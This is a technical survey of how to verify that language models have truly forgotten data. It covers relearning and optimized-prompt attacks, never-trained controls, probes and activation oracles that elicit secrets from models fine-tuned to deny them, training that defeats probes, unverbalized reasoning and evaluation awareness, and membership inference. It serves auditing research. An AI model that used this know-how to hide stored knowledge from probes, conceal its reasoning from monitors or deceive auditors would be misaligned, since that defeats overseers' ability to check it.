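Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, deliberately produced a false pass. They added random noise to a model's weights, which lowered its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. After retraining, accuracy was 53.5%. Someone who checked only whether retraining raised accuracy would rate this model as perfectly resistant to relearning, although the noise had removed almost none of its knowledge.

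### Searching for a better question

A customer who can't retrain a model can still vary the questions. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a second language model that rewrites each question. A judge scores how much of the hidden answer each version draws out, and the most revealing versions go into the next round, for up to 4,220 prompts per question. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one attempt succeeded. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

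| Test and unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 replies without refining the prompt | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| TOFU, RMU | 0.3% | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| TOFU, one kind of refusal training | 0.0% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| Hazardous biology, another kind of refusal training | 32.0% | 66.0% | 93.0% |
| Hazardous biology, gradient ascent with a retain set | 21.0% | 24.0% | 31.0% |

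Rybak and colleagues conclude that standard tests can greatly understate how much knowledge an attacker can recover. They also find that neither the usual scores nor a model's behavior under relearning predicted REBEL's success well, so a verifier can't replace one kind of test with another.

The 93% figure needs more caution because the biology questions have four options, and even a model that guesses at random would almost certainly pick the right letter at least once in 1,000 attempts. REBEL's prompt writer is also given the correct answer and the probability of each option, so it can keep adjusting the prompt until the model picks the right letter. That might work even on a model with no knowledge of biology. The TOFU results are stronger evidence because the model has to produce an answer in words, but there too the prompt writer is working toward a known answer.

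### When the test supplies the answer

Soft prompts are an extreme case of this problem. A normal prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. A tester with access to the weights can skip the vocabulary and adjust the numbers directly until the model produces a target text. Researchers have used soft prompts to extract supposedly forgotten information, and have taken success as evidence that unlearning had failed.

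Chen, Xu and colleagues ran the same attack on models that had never learned the text. They used TOFU, a dataset about fictional authors, and counted the soft tokens needed to make the model produce each answer.

| Llama 2 7B | Average number of soft tokens |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the invented authors | 3.07 |
| Trained on them | 2.95 |
| Trained on them, then unlearned with one of seven methods | 3.06–3.40 |

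The attack worked about equally well on all the models, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a model has learned, forgotten or never seen a fact. It also made a model output random strings, which came from the optimization and not from the model's memory. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten produced more than 400. Each character was drawn from a set of 94 and carries about 6.6 bits, so 150 characters carry roughly 980. A single soft token in this model consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to hold 980 bits.

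Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, raise a similar concern about optimized prompts made of ordinary tokens. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. In an earlier study, such a prompt got an unlearned model to answer about 55% of nearly 1,300 four-way questions, and storing that many answers takes about 1,430 bits. The prompt therefore had room for those answers, but this doesn't show that it contained them. The search for the prompt used fewer than ten questions, so it could hardly have collected the other answers directly.

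The result also depended on the answer format. With an optimized prompt, the unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but gave the right answer in its own words only 26.3% of the time. The lower figure is a better measure of how useful the model would be to somebody who wants instructions, but a developer who claims that the knowledge is absent still has to explain the higher one.

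Retraining can cause false alarms as well. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so higher accuracy on questions left out of the retraining doesn't always mean that a model has recovered knowledge.

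This objection does not apply to every recovery. Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment with an RMU model that scored 29.9% on hazardous biology. Training it on five examples from the retain set, the material it was meant to keep, raised the score to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Those five examples could not have contained the answers to more than a thousand other questions.

A simple check for any optimized attack is to aim it at a false answer. If a search can make the model output the false year "1949" as easily as the true year "1948", getting the true year is no evidence that the model still stores it.

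### What a never-trained control adds

The best protection against a false alarm is to run the same test on a control model that never saw the forget set. Suppose an auditor retrains three models on the facts in T and then asks each one 157 four-choice questions about V.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% |
| Unlearned | 28% | 62% |
| Never-trained control | 25% | 31% |

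The unlearned model gained 34 points, but a model can gain a few points just by learning how the questions work, as the control did, so the relevant comparison is between their final scores. The unlearned model ended 31 points above the control, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so it must still have held many of the answers. The original model is 39 points above the control, so the unlearned model kept about four fifths of that advantage.

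If the unlearned model had ended at 34%, an auditor without a control might have reported a six-point recovery. The gap to the control would be only three points, well within the margin of error. That result would not show that any knowledge had survived, though it couldn't rule out that a little had.

A control matters even more when the retraining data includes the facts that the test covers, because any model will eventually learn them. The evidence is then how quickly the model learns them compared with the control. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues ran such a comparison on TOFU with a small Llama model. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. A score of 1 means that the model can produce the whole answer without seeing any of it. Their own method, FRP, sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the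 forget set than for other text.

| Passes through the retraining data | Never-trained control | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

After one pass over the retraining data, the RMU model reproduced more than the control did after ten. The difference must come from the earlier training, because both models saw the same retraining data. The control's rise to 0.365 is new learning, which an auditor without a control would have counted as recovery.

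With FRP, the model scores only 0.052 above the control after one pass, but 0.387 above it after ten. FRP slowed the return of the knowledge but did not remove all of it. It also lowered the model's score on material meant to be kept from 0.593, the control's level, to 0.405.

Before any retraining, the model treated with RMU scored below the control. A model that had never seen the facts wouldn't do so badly on them, so too low a score can reveal that the developer suppressed something.

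*UNO* (2025) used the same kind of control for image generators. On handwritten digits, all the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class after retraining than a model trained without it, but on photographs of faces they all produced more. A method's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

For invented facts, any existing model can serve as a control. For knowledge that is widespread on the internet, a control has to be trained from scratch on filtered data. *UNO* skipped one large image dataset because this training would have cost too much. Without a control, an auditor can still get some evidence from independent facts, false target answers, and attacks too small to teach the model much.

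### Methods built to resist relearning

The strongest recent results come from methods that change parts of the model that retraining does not easily restore. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) analyzes how hidden states move during unlearning and retraining. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation reflect patterns that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the model along these directions, so retraining on related text, which uses the same directions, quickly reverses the change.

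With a simplified linear model of training, they estimate the share of the change that retraining undoes along direction k as

1 − exp(−a·σₖ²·T)

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction, T here is the number of retraining steps and a is a constant. If retraining has undone 99% of the change in one direction, it has undone only about 4.5% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method removes the high-variance directions from the unlearning objective, which pushes the change into the others. It works best in combination with an earlier technique that filters the weight updates in a similar way.

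They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure. Each cell for the two methods shows accuracy after unlearning, followed by accuracy after retraining on T.

| Questions | Original model | RMU | Best combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Years of historical events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

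The biology result is close to the 25% that guessing would produce. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%, so the low biology score doesn't appear to come from a general collapse. The attack was also strong enough to restore much of what RMU had suppressed. A never-trained control would add little here, because it could only guard against wrongly concluding that the method had failed, and the attack recovered hardly any knowledge.

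This is a much better result than any in Deeb and Roger's experiments on knowledge from the original training, but the model may still retain some of the knowledge. With 157 questions, an observed accuracy of 26.4% has a 95% upper limit of about 33%, which is what a model would score if it knew 11% of the answers and guessed the rest. Xiao and colleagues note that their evaluation focuses on relearning. It doesn't cover prompts designed to get around the unlearning, or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely and has sometimes revived forgotten knowledge in other models.

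*RepSelect* (2026), which also restricts unlearning to selected directions, reports more forgetting and less relearning than the methods it was compared with. Its tests use the worst result across ten passes of retraining. They also include an attacker who knows how the method works and aims every update at the part of the model the method edits. A defense tested only against standard attacks may fail against such an attacker.

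### Stating the attack budget

Passing a removal test means that a particular attempt to recover the knowledge failed. A claim of removal should specify how much effort that attempt involved, because slightly more effort can reverse the result. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested a model hardened against relearning an unwanted behavior. After retraining on ten examples, the model showed the behavior in about 2% to 3% of test cases. After 25 examples, the rate was 88.3%. The experiment concerned a behavior rather than a set of facts.

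The result of retraining depends on the learning rate and the choice of data as well as the number of examples. In the TOFU experiments by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, one pass of retraining raised the RMU model's extraction strength to 0.461. When they halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, it reached only 0.047. At ten times the original rate it reached 0.134, because the retraining damaged the model. Retraining on the forgotten facts alone gave 0.038, while adding the retained facts gave 0.461, although the larger dataset also meant more training steps. A tester who tried only one of the less effective settings would have certified a model whose knowledge was easy to restore.

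Deeb and Roger ran into the same problem with a method designed to make retraining difficult. When they tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from retraining the original model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) also found that none of the unlearning methods it tested on hazardous biology prevented relearning when the search over learning rates was wide enough. The methods from Xiao and colleagues and from *RepSelect* appeared a few months later, so that result doesn't show whether they would prevent relearning.

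Feng and colleagues suggest that testers also disclose an injection budget, a limit on how much new information the test may put into the model. A useful report therefore gives both the effort spent on recovery and the amount of help that the test supplied. It might say:

Training made up to ten passes over 628 related facts, with six learning rates and two question formats. Accuracy on 157 facts left out of that training stayed within seven percentage points of a never-trained control.

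This record of failed attacks supports the claim that someone with the same access and a similar budget would probably recover little, but no such record can prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

The size of the budget should depend on who has access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can retrain a copy for as long as they like and try any number of settings. If people can only send messages to a hosted assistant, they can't retrain it, and suppression may be enough, provided it survives a determined search for better prompts. But some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can use an ordinary fine-tuning service to recover private data without seeing the weights.

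How thorough the removal must be also depends on its purpose. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may require only making dangerous information hard enough to get, rather than removing it. A person who asks the developer to delete their medical letters may want more than that. Whether the developer honored the request is a separate question about the training data. A model that can no longer state the diagnosis may still show signs of having trained on the letters.

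## Reading a model's internal activations for concealed knowledge

After unlearning, the medical assistant may answer "I don't know" when asked about the diagnosis. A relearning test trains the model further to see whether that answer changes. A verifier with white-box access can also examine the activations behind the reply without changing the model.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and after each one, every token has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. A 500-token conversation therefore produces about 74 million numbers, with no labels to show what they represent. A verifier needs a tool to interpret them, and its interpretations can be wrong.

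### Probes and other simple tools

A linear probe answers one yes-or-no question about a hidden state h. It computes

score = w·h + b

and outputs "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold. Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To train the probe, the verifier collects hidden states for which the right answer is known and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups.

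Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, trained a probe of this kind to detect falsehoods, using 306 pairs of short conversations. In each pair, the user asks for accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other, but the assistant writes the same sentence in both, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The probe therefore can't rely on the assistant's wording to tell the two apart.

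Unlike a probe, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder do not need labelled examples for each question. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the tokens the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at that layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry has a short description, such as "references to precious metals", based on the texts in which it is active.

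### Three models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compare such tools with ordinary questioning. They fine-tuned each model they tested to use a piece of information while denying having it.

One group of models gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A second group receives an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. These models follow the instruction, which might be to reply in Polish or to use exactly three sentences, but refuse to reveal it. A third group answers questions about subjects such as health as if it knew whether the user is a man or a woman, but says it has no such information.

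A smaller model served as the auditor. It was given the type of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of one tool.

The best black-box method was prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and the user's gender, but they did badly on the hidden word, often producing a wrong word such as "secret". Prefilling worked much better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, so fine-tuning seems to have suppressed only the English word.

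The white-box tools helped the auditor with the instruction and the gender, though less than prefilling did. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original models, before fine-tuning. Those readings did not help the auditor, except slightly with the instruction, because the original model could already decode some Base64. The useful readings therefore came from something fine-tuning had added.

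The logit lens showed "gold" and its translations near the top of its list when the models gave hints, but showed much less evidence of the word when the auditor demanded it outright. A model can refuse without working out the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret during a refusal. A verifier should therefore also take readings while the model does something that requires the information.

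### A model that answers questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds a hidden state v from the examined model to the oracle's own hidden state h:

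h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added state the same length as h, so states from different layers have comparable effects.

The researchers trained the oracle's adapter on about a million examples with known answers. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the passage that the hidden states came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive, and 64,000 were questions about the instructions the examined model had received. None of the examples came from a fine-tuned model. Training took about ten hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, so an auditor with access to the weights could afford the training.

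Karvonen and colleagues then recorded activations while the secret-keeping models declined to answer and asked the oracle one question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

| Secret | Best black-box method | Best earlier white-box method | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | Mostly failed | 4% | 21% |
| Hidden instruction | Over 90% | 52% | 59% |
| User's gender | Over 90% | Below the oracle | On a par with the best black-box method or better |

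White-box access gave the clearest advantage on the hidden word, where questioning had failed. For the hidden instruction, prefilling was simpler and more successful. Asking the model directly was also simpler and more successful for facts that it doesn't conceal. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models named the right food, sport or other attribute about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly.

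An oracle can also give a correct answer by reconstructing text the examined model has just read. If the medical letters are in the context window, an oracle that names the diagnosis shows only that the letters were there, which is easier to check in a log. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) therefore recommends testing oracles on questions that are hard for a monitor that sees only the text. The secret-word task meets this condition when the activations come from a prompt that contains neither the word nor a hint, because a correct answer must then draw on what the model learned in training.

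### How far to trust an oracle's answer

An oracle that is right 21% of the time can still be useful if the verifier can tell which answers are right. Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often guess and don't express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ways to measure an oracle's uncertainty. They tested four oracles on models hiding one of 20 words, with 6,000 questions for each oracle and method.

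| Examined model | Correct in free text | Correct when scoring the 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

Choosing one of the 20 words at random would be right 5% of the time. For the last column, the researchers computed how probable each of the 20 words was as the oracle's answer and took the most probable one, instead of letting the oracle write freely. Most of the errors in free text were words such as "secret", "password" or "yes", which took probability away from the real answer.

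Asking the Gemma 2 oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information, because it wrote "100" practically every time. A better method was to ask the same question 20 times and use the share of replies that agreed as the measure of confidence. In one example, the oracle gave a confidence of 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while the agreement was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

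The researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score would give 50%. The result was 40% to 53% for the oracle's stated confidence, 72% to 89% for agreement among replies, and 92% to 96% for the probabilities of the 20 words. When answers were ranked by this last method, at least 90% of those in the more confident half were correct.

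These figures assume that the secret is on the list. The candidates' probabilities add up to 100% even if the model hides some other word or nothing, so a verifier needs to run the same test on a model without the secret. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues cite Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), who tested oracles on safety tasks and found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check.

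### Training an oracle on the model it will inspect

An oracle can be trained on the fine-tuned model it will inspect, to account for how fine-tuning changed that model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) reports that this can make the oracle less effective. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained oracles on different copies. The table shows how often each kind of oracle found the hidden word in models that were willing to give hints and were fine-tuned only on the secret-word game.

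| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot mainly affected the word hidden by the model that supplied the training activations. For models that hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on a moon-hiding model did the reverse. For models that refused to discuss their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

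The information did reach the oracle, because a linear probe on its late layers could still identify which of the five words the examined model was hiding. But the oracle didn't use it to give the right answer. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's own fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the hidden word rose again. A plausible explanation is that the word left a trace in all the training activations but was almost never the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it during training.

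A vendor could create such a blind spot by accident. If it trains an oracle on the medical assistant after the assistant has been fine-tuned on the letters, the diagnosis might be the one thing the oracle fails to report. Planting a different secret as a check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the leaf oracle could still find "moon". An oracle trained on the assistant before that fine-tuning is safer, and a disagreement between the two oracles would be worth investigating.

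### Traces after unlearning

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a different kind of probe on unlearned models. Without changing the unlearned model, they trained a new output layer at each layer to turn hidden states directly into text. They trained it on 80% of the questions in the forget set and tested it on the other 20%.

These probes usually recovered more about invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology than the models' own answers revealed. Several models that had unlearned news articles reproduced almost none of the text, but the probes recovered substantial passages from several layers. When asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model treated with negative preference optimization answered 2004, while the probe on one of its late layers gave the correct year, 2005.

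How well RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles hidden states for the forget set, appeared to work depended on the probe. It did well against earlier linear probes, which had to pick one of four answers to each biology question. The new probes wrote full answers and recovered more from the RMU model than its multiple-choice score suggested. The model had scored 31.2%, close to guessing, compared with roughly 42% for two rival methods, where a lower score indicates better unlearning.

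To explain how a model can hold information that its answers don't show, Reisizadeh and colleagues analyze its last step. The output layer computes a score for every token, Wh + b, where W is a table of weights, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(score i) / Σⱼ e^(score j)

Suppose a diagnosis of lymphoma moves h in a direction that raises every token's score by the same amount, c. The numerator and denominator of each token's probability both grow by a factor of e^c, so the probabilities stay the same. A probe that measures h along this direction can read the diagnosis, even though the diagnosis has no effect on the next token. The researchers prove a more general version, in which the information in the output shrinks towards zero as the effect on the scores becomes more even, while the information in h does not. This proves that such concealment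 is possible, but the probe experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

Testing on held-out questions rules out the simplest error, that the probe merely memorized the answers in its training data. Reisizadeh and colleagues also compared the readings with the model before unlearning and with the unlearned model's own output. They report no comparison with a model that never saw the forget set. That comparison matters because the new output layer, which has about 131 million adjustable weights for Llama 2 7B, could learn a great deal about what typical answers look like. It was also widely known that Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never read the article might also produce the right year. The experiments are good evidence that unlearned models' hidden states contain more than their answers reveal, but they can't show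 how much of the recovered text came from the forget set.

The researchers then used a method called PARS to train models both to suppress the answers and to defeat the probes. On questions about invented authors, PARS lowered the score for revealing answers from 26.7 to 13.0. With 64 sampled answers per question, the score was still 73.7, compared with 84.3 before unlearning. RMU scored 96.7 on this measure, higher than the original model, so the measure must reflect something besides retained knowledge. Training a model against a probe also makes that probe a poor test of the model, so an auditor needs a kind of probe that the developer didn't use.

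### What a positive reading proves

If a probe finds the diagnosis, a verifier still has to determine whether the model uses it. A probe may pick up a by-product of the computation that no later step depends on, like the direction that raises all scores equally. A probe may also do part of the inference itself. An oracle is a capable language model, so if the activations contain only "oncologist" and "every second Thursday", it may infer cancer even if the examined model did not.

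An intervention can test whether the model uses the information a probe reads. The verifier changes the hidden state along the direction the probe reads, lets the model continue, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Changes of the same size in random directions serve as a control, because any large disturbance can alter the text. Probes could read PIN digits in Qwen3-8B, but the digits largely failed this test, so the main evidence of their influence was the model's output.

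If a diagnosis can be decoded from a model's activations but the model doesn't use it, a vendor who claims the facts are absent is wrong, provided that a never-trained control doesn't give the same reading. The vendor could still be right that the facts don't influence messages to the employer. Unused hazardous knowledge is still a danger if others can retrain the model.

### What a negative reading leaves open

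A probe may find nothing because it was applied to the wrong layer. When Torrielli and colleagues used activations from halfway through Qwen3.6-27B's layers, the oracle identified 6% of the secret words, about the rate expected from guessing. With activations from three quarters of the way through, it identified 41%. They could choose the better layer because they already knew the secret words.

The information may also be in a form that the probe doesn't detect, as with RMU and the four-option probes. In the experiment with invented people, the models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A probe trained on yes-or-no examples might have missed knowledge that the models could state in full.

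Activations also reflect only what the model computes for a particular text. Facts stored in the weights may leave no trace in a conversation that doesn't use them. A negative result therefore applies only to the prompts, layers and tools that the verifier tried. It is stronger evidence if the same procedure finds a comparable secret in another copy of the model, although even this check can fail because of the blind spots.

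### Why planted secrets are easier to find

Most evidence for these tools comes from secrets that researchers planted, and planting a secret can make it easier to detect. Training a model on a few hundred examples about one word can shift its activations towards that word even in unrelated conversations. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, this problem made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the hidden word. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material, and the tools' advantage shrank.

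Bersia and Gaintseva found that linear probes could identify the hidden word almost perfectly, even in unrelated conversations. But the training and test data both included examples from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have learned to recognize each model by some incidental feature instead of detecting the word. A stricter test would train the probe on some models that hide "leaf" and test it on other models that hide the same word.

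The designers also know what they are looking for. They tell the auditor that there is a secret word, ask about it, and use examples with known answers to choose which layer to read. Karvonen and colleagues ran one test with an open question. They gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditor using the oracle's replies scored about 2 out of 5, where a 2 meant identifying the rough topic, such as finance, but not that the advice was harmful. This was slightly better than questioning the models without such a tool.

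A probe's flags are also less reliable when concealment is rare. Suppose a probe flags 90% of replies that conceal something and 1% of the others. In a test where half of the replies conceal something, about 99% of the flags are correct. If only one reply in 1,000 does, 100,000 replies will produce about 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the flags are correct.

Casademunt and colleagues studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects, rather than models with planted secrets. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about topics such as the Tiananmen protests and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they evidently held some of the information.

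The methods ranked differently here. Having the model write the user's next message, one of the best methods for planted secrets, produced less honest answers than asking it directly. Fine-tuning one model on honest answers about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts it revealed across ten replies from 26% to 73%. The training didn't cover the censored subjects, so it couldn't have supplied those facts.

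White-box access had no clear advantage at detecting falsehoods either. The researchers showed a censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored model judged almost as well as an uncensored one. Compared with this method, the linear probe did about as well on the smaller Qwen3 model and worse on the larger one, though it took less compute. These models had learned to avoid certain statements but apparently not to misjudge their accuracy, and a model trained to deceive auditors might do both.

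### Reasoning that leaves no text

For several years, a monitor could learn much about how a model reached an answer by reading the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. If the medical assistant works out in its activations that the employer should not propose a Thursday, its written reasoning may never mention the letters. Activations would then be one of the few places to look for the missing steps. The institute also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, which fits the error rates of current oracles.

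The same difficulty affects behavioral tests, since a model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to look for this suspicion. The researchers ask the oracle whether the examined model believes it is being evaluated or deployed, and compare how strongly the oracle favors each answer. They repeat the question with the options reversed, because an oracle may prefer whichever comes last, and take readings at three depths. The researchers again trained the examined model for the purpose. Success would show that an oracle can detect the belief they instilled, but a commercial model might represent its suspicion differently.

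## Testing whether a record was in the training data

A person who asks the developer to delete their medical letters may want a model that can no longer output the diagnosis. They may also want proof that the developer never trained on the letters, or that the current model comes from a new training run without them. Relearning tests and probes can't settle either claim about past training, because they examine only the information in the current model.

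Membership inference uses a model's behavior to estimate whether a given record was in its training data. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the texts it is trained on, so a text with an unusually low loss (the average of −log P(token) over its tokens) is more likely to have been in the training data.

### Comparing models trained with and without the record

Any model finds "please bring this letter to your appointment" easy to predict, so a low loss alone proves little. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, which corrects for this with reference models that the tester trains in the same way as the model under test. Each reference model sees a random half of a large pool of texts, so about half of them train on the letter. Their losses on the letter form two distributions, one for the models that trained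 on it and one for the rest. The tester then measures the loss of the model under test and computes

Λ = p(loss | trained with the letter) / p(loss | trained without it)

If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the letter was in the training data. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

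Suppose the loss on the letter averages 2.40 for models that trained on it and 2.45 for those that didn't, and each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the tester can flag the letter only if the loss is below about 2.33. Only 9% of the models that trained on the letter have a loss that low, so the test misses 91% of them.

Researchers often summarize such a test by its AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test. The test in the example has an AUC of 0.76, which makes it seem much better than its detection rate of 9% does.

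### Detection rates for single documents

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that five simpler attacks barely beat chance on most kinds of text when tested on language models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They attributed earlier reports of success to test sets in which the texts outside the training data were newer than those inside it, so an attack could succeed by telling newer texts from older ones.

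Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) then ran the full likelihood-ratio attack on a large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and settled on 128 reference models per attack. When the models saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and was only 0.553 for the largest. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by just 0.2%.

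Repeating texts in training helped the attack more: it had an AUC of 0.744 on a small model that saw half as many texts twice, compared with 0.620 on one that saw all the texts once. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the attack's success on a text and whether they could extract that text from the model. This supports treating claims about what a model was trained on as separate from claims about what information is absent from it.

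Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can train 128 close copies of it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured what a tester could detect with one nearly perfect reference model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose weights, training data and data order are public. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training and swapped in new documents at 0.2% of the positions. The documents came from 7,814 matched pairs, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. The published model was the reference model because it had trained on the same data except for the swapped documents.

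In 4,832 pairs, both documents were new to the model and one was included in the training data once. The included document gained more in probability than its partner in 85% of these pairs. The average effect is therefore clear, but it varies too much between documents to identify single ones reliably. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test detected 3.8% of the included documents. A score that accounts for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%. Short posts from question-and-answer sites were much easier to detect than long scientific papers. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the simpler score detected 52% of the posts and 5.5% of the papers.

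The detection rate for papers rose to 41% when the training data contained four copies and 79% when it contained eight, though each figure is based on about 100 pairs. After the usual further training that turns a model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

Weak evidence also adds up across documents. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. With a reference that is easier to obtain, the published model from before this stage of training, it needed 87 pairs. A patient with many documents on file could in principle use such a test, but would need comparable letters that the developer certainly never had.

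The comparison documents must be the same kind as the documents being tested, because training on some papers also makes other papers more probable. In this experiment, that effect was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 papers the model had never seen with posts from question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

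*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 published attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by two attacks, one of which relates a text's loss to its compressed size. That attack scored only 0.517 in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, who matched their pairs of texts for predictability. Shi and colleagues matched texts for quality, date and vocabulary but not for predictability, which may explain part of the gap. When they deliberately mismatched the training and non-training texts, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42.

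### Near-copies

Records often have near-copies, since clinics reuse templates and news sites republish each other's articles with small changes. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how near-copies affect the likelihood-ratio attack. They fine-tuned many copies of a model with 2.8 billion weights on news articles. When the training data contained no near-copy of an article, the attack identified almost perfectly whether the article itself was included, so membership inference can work very well after fine-tuning.

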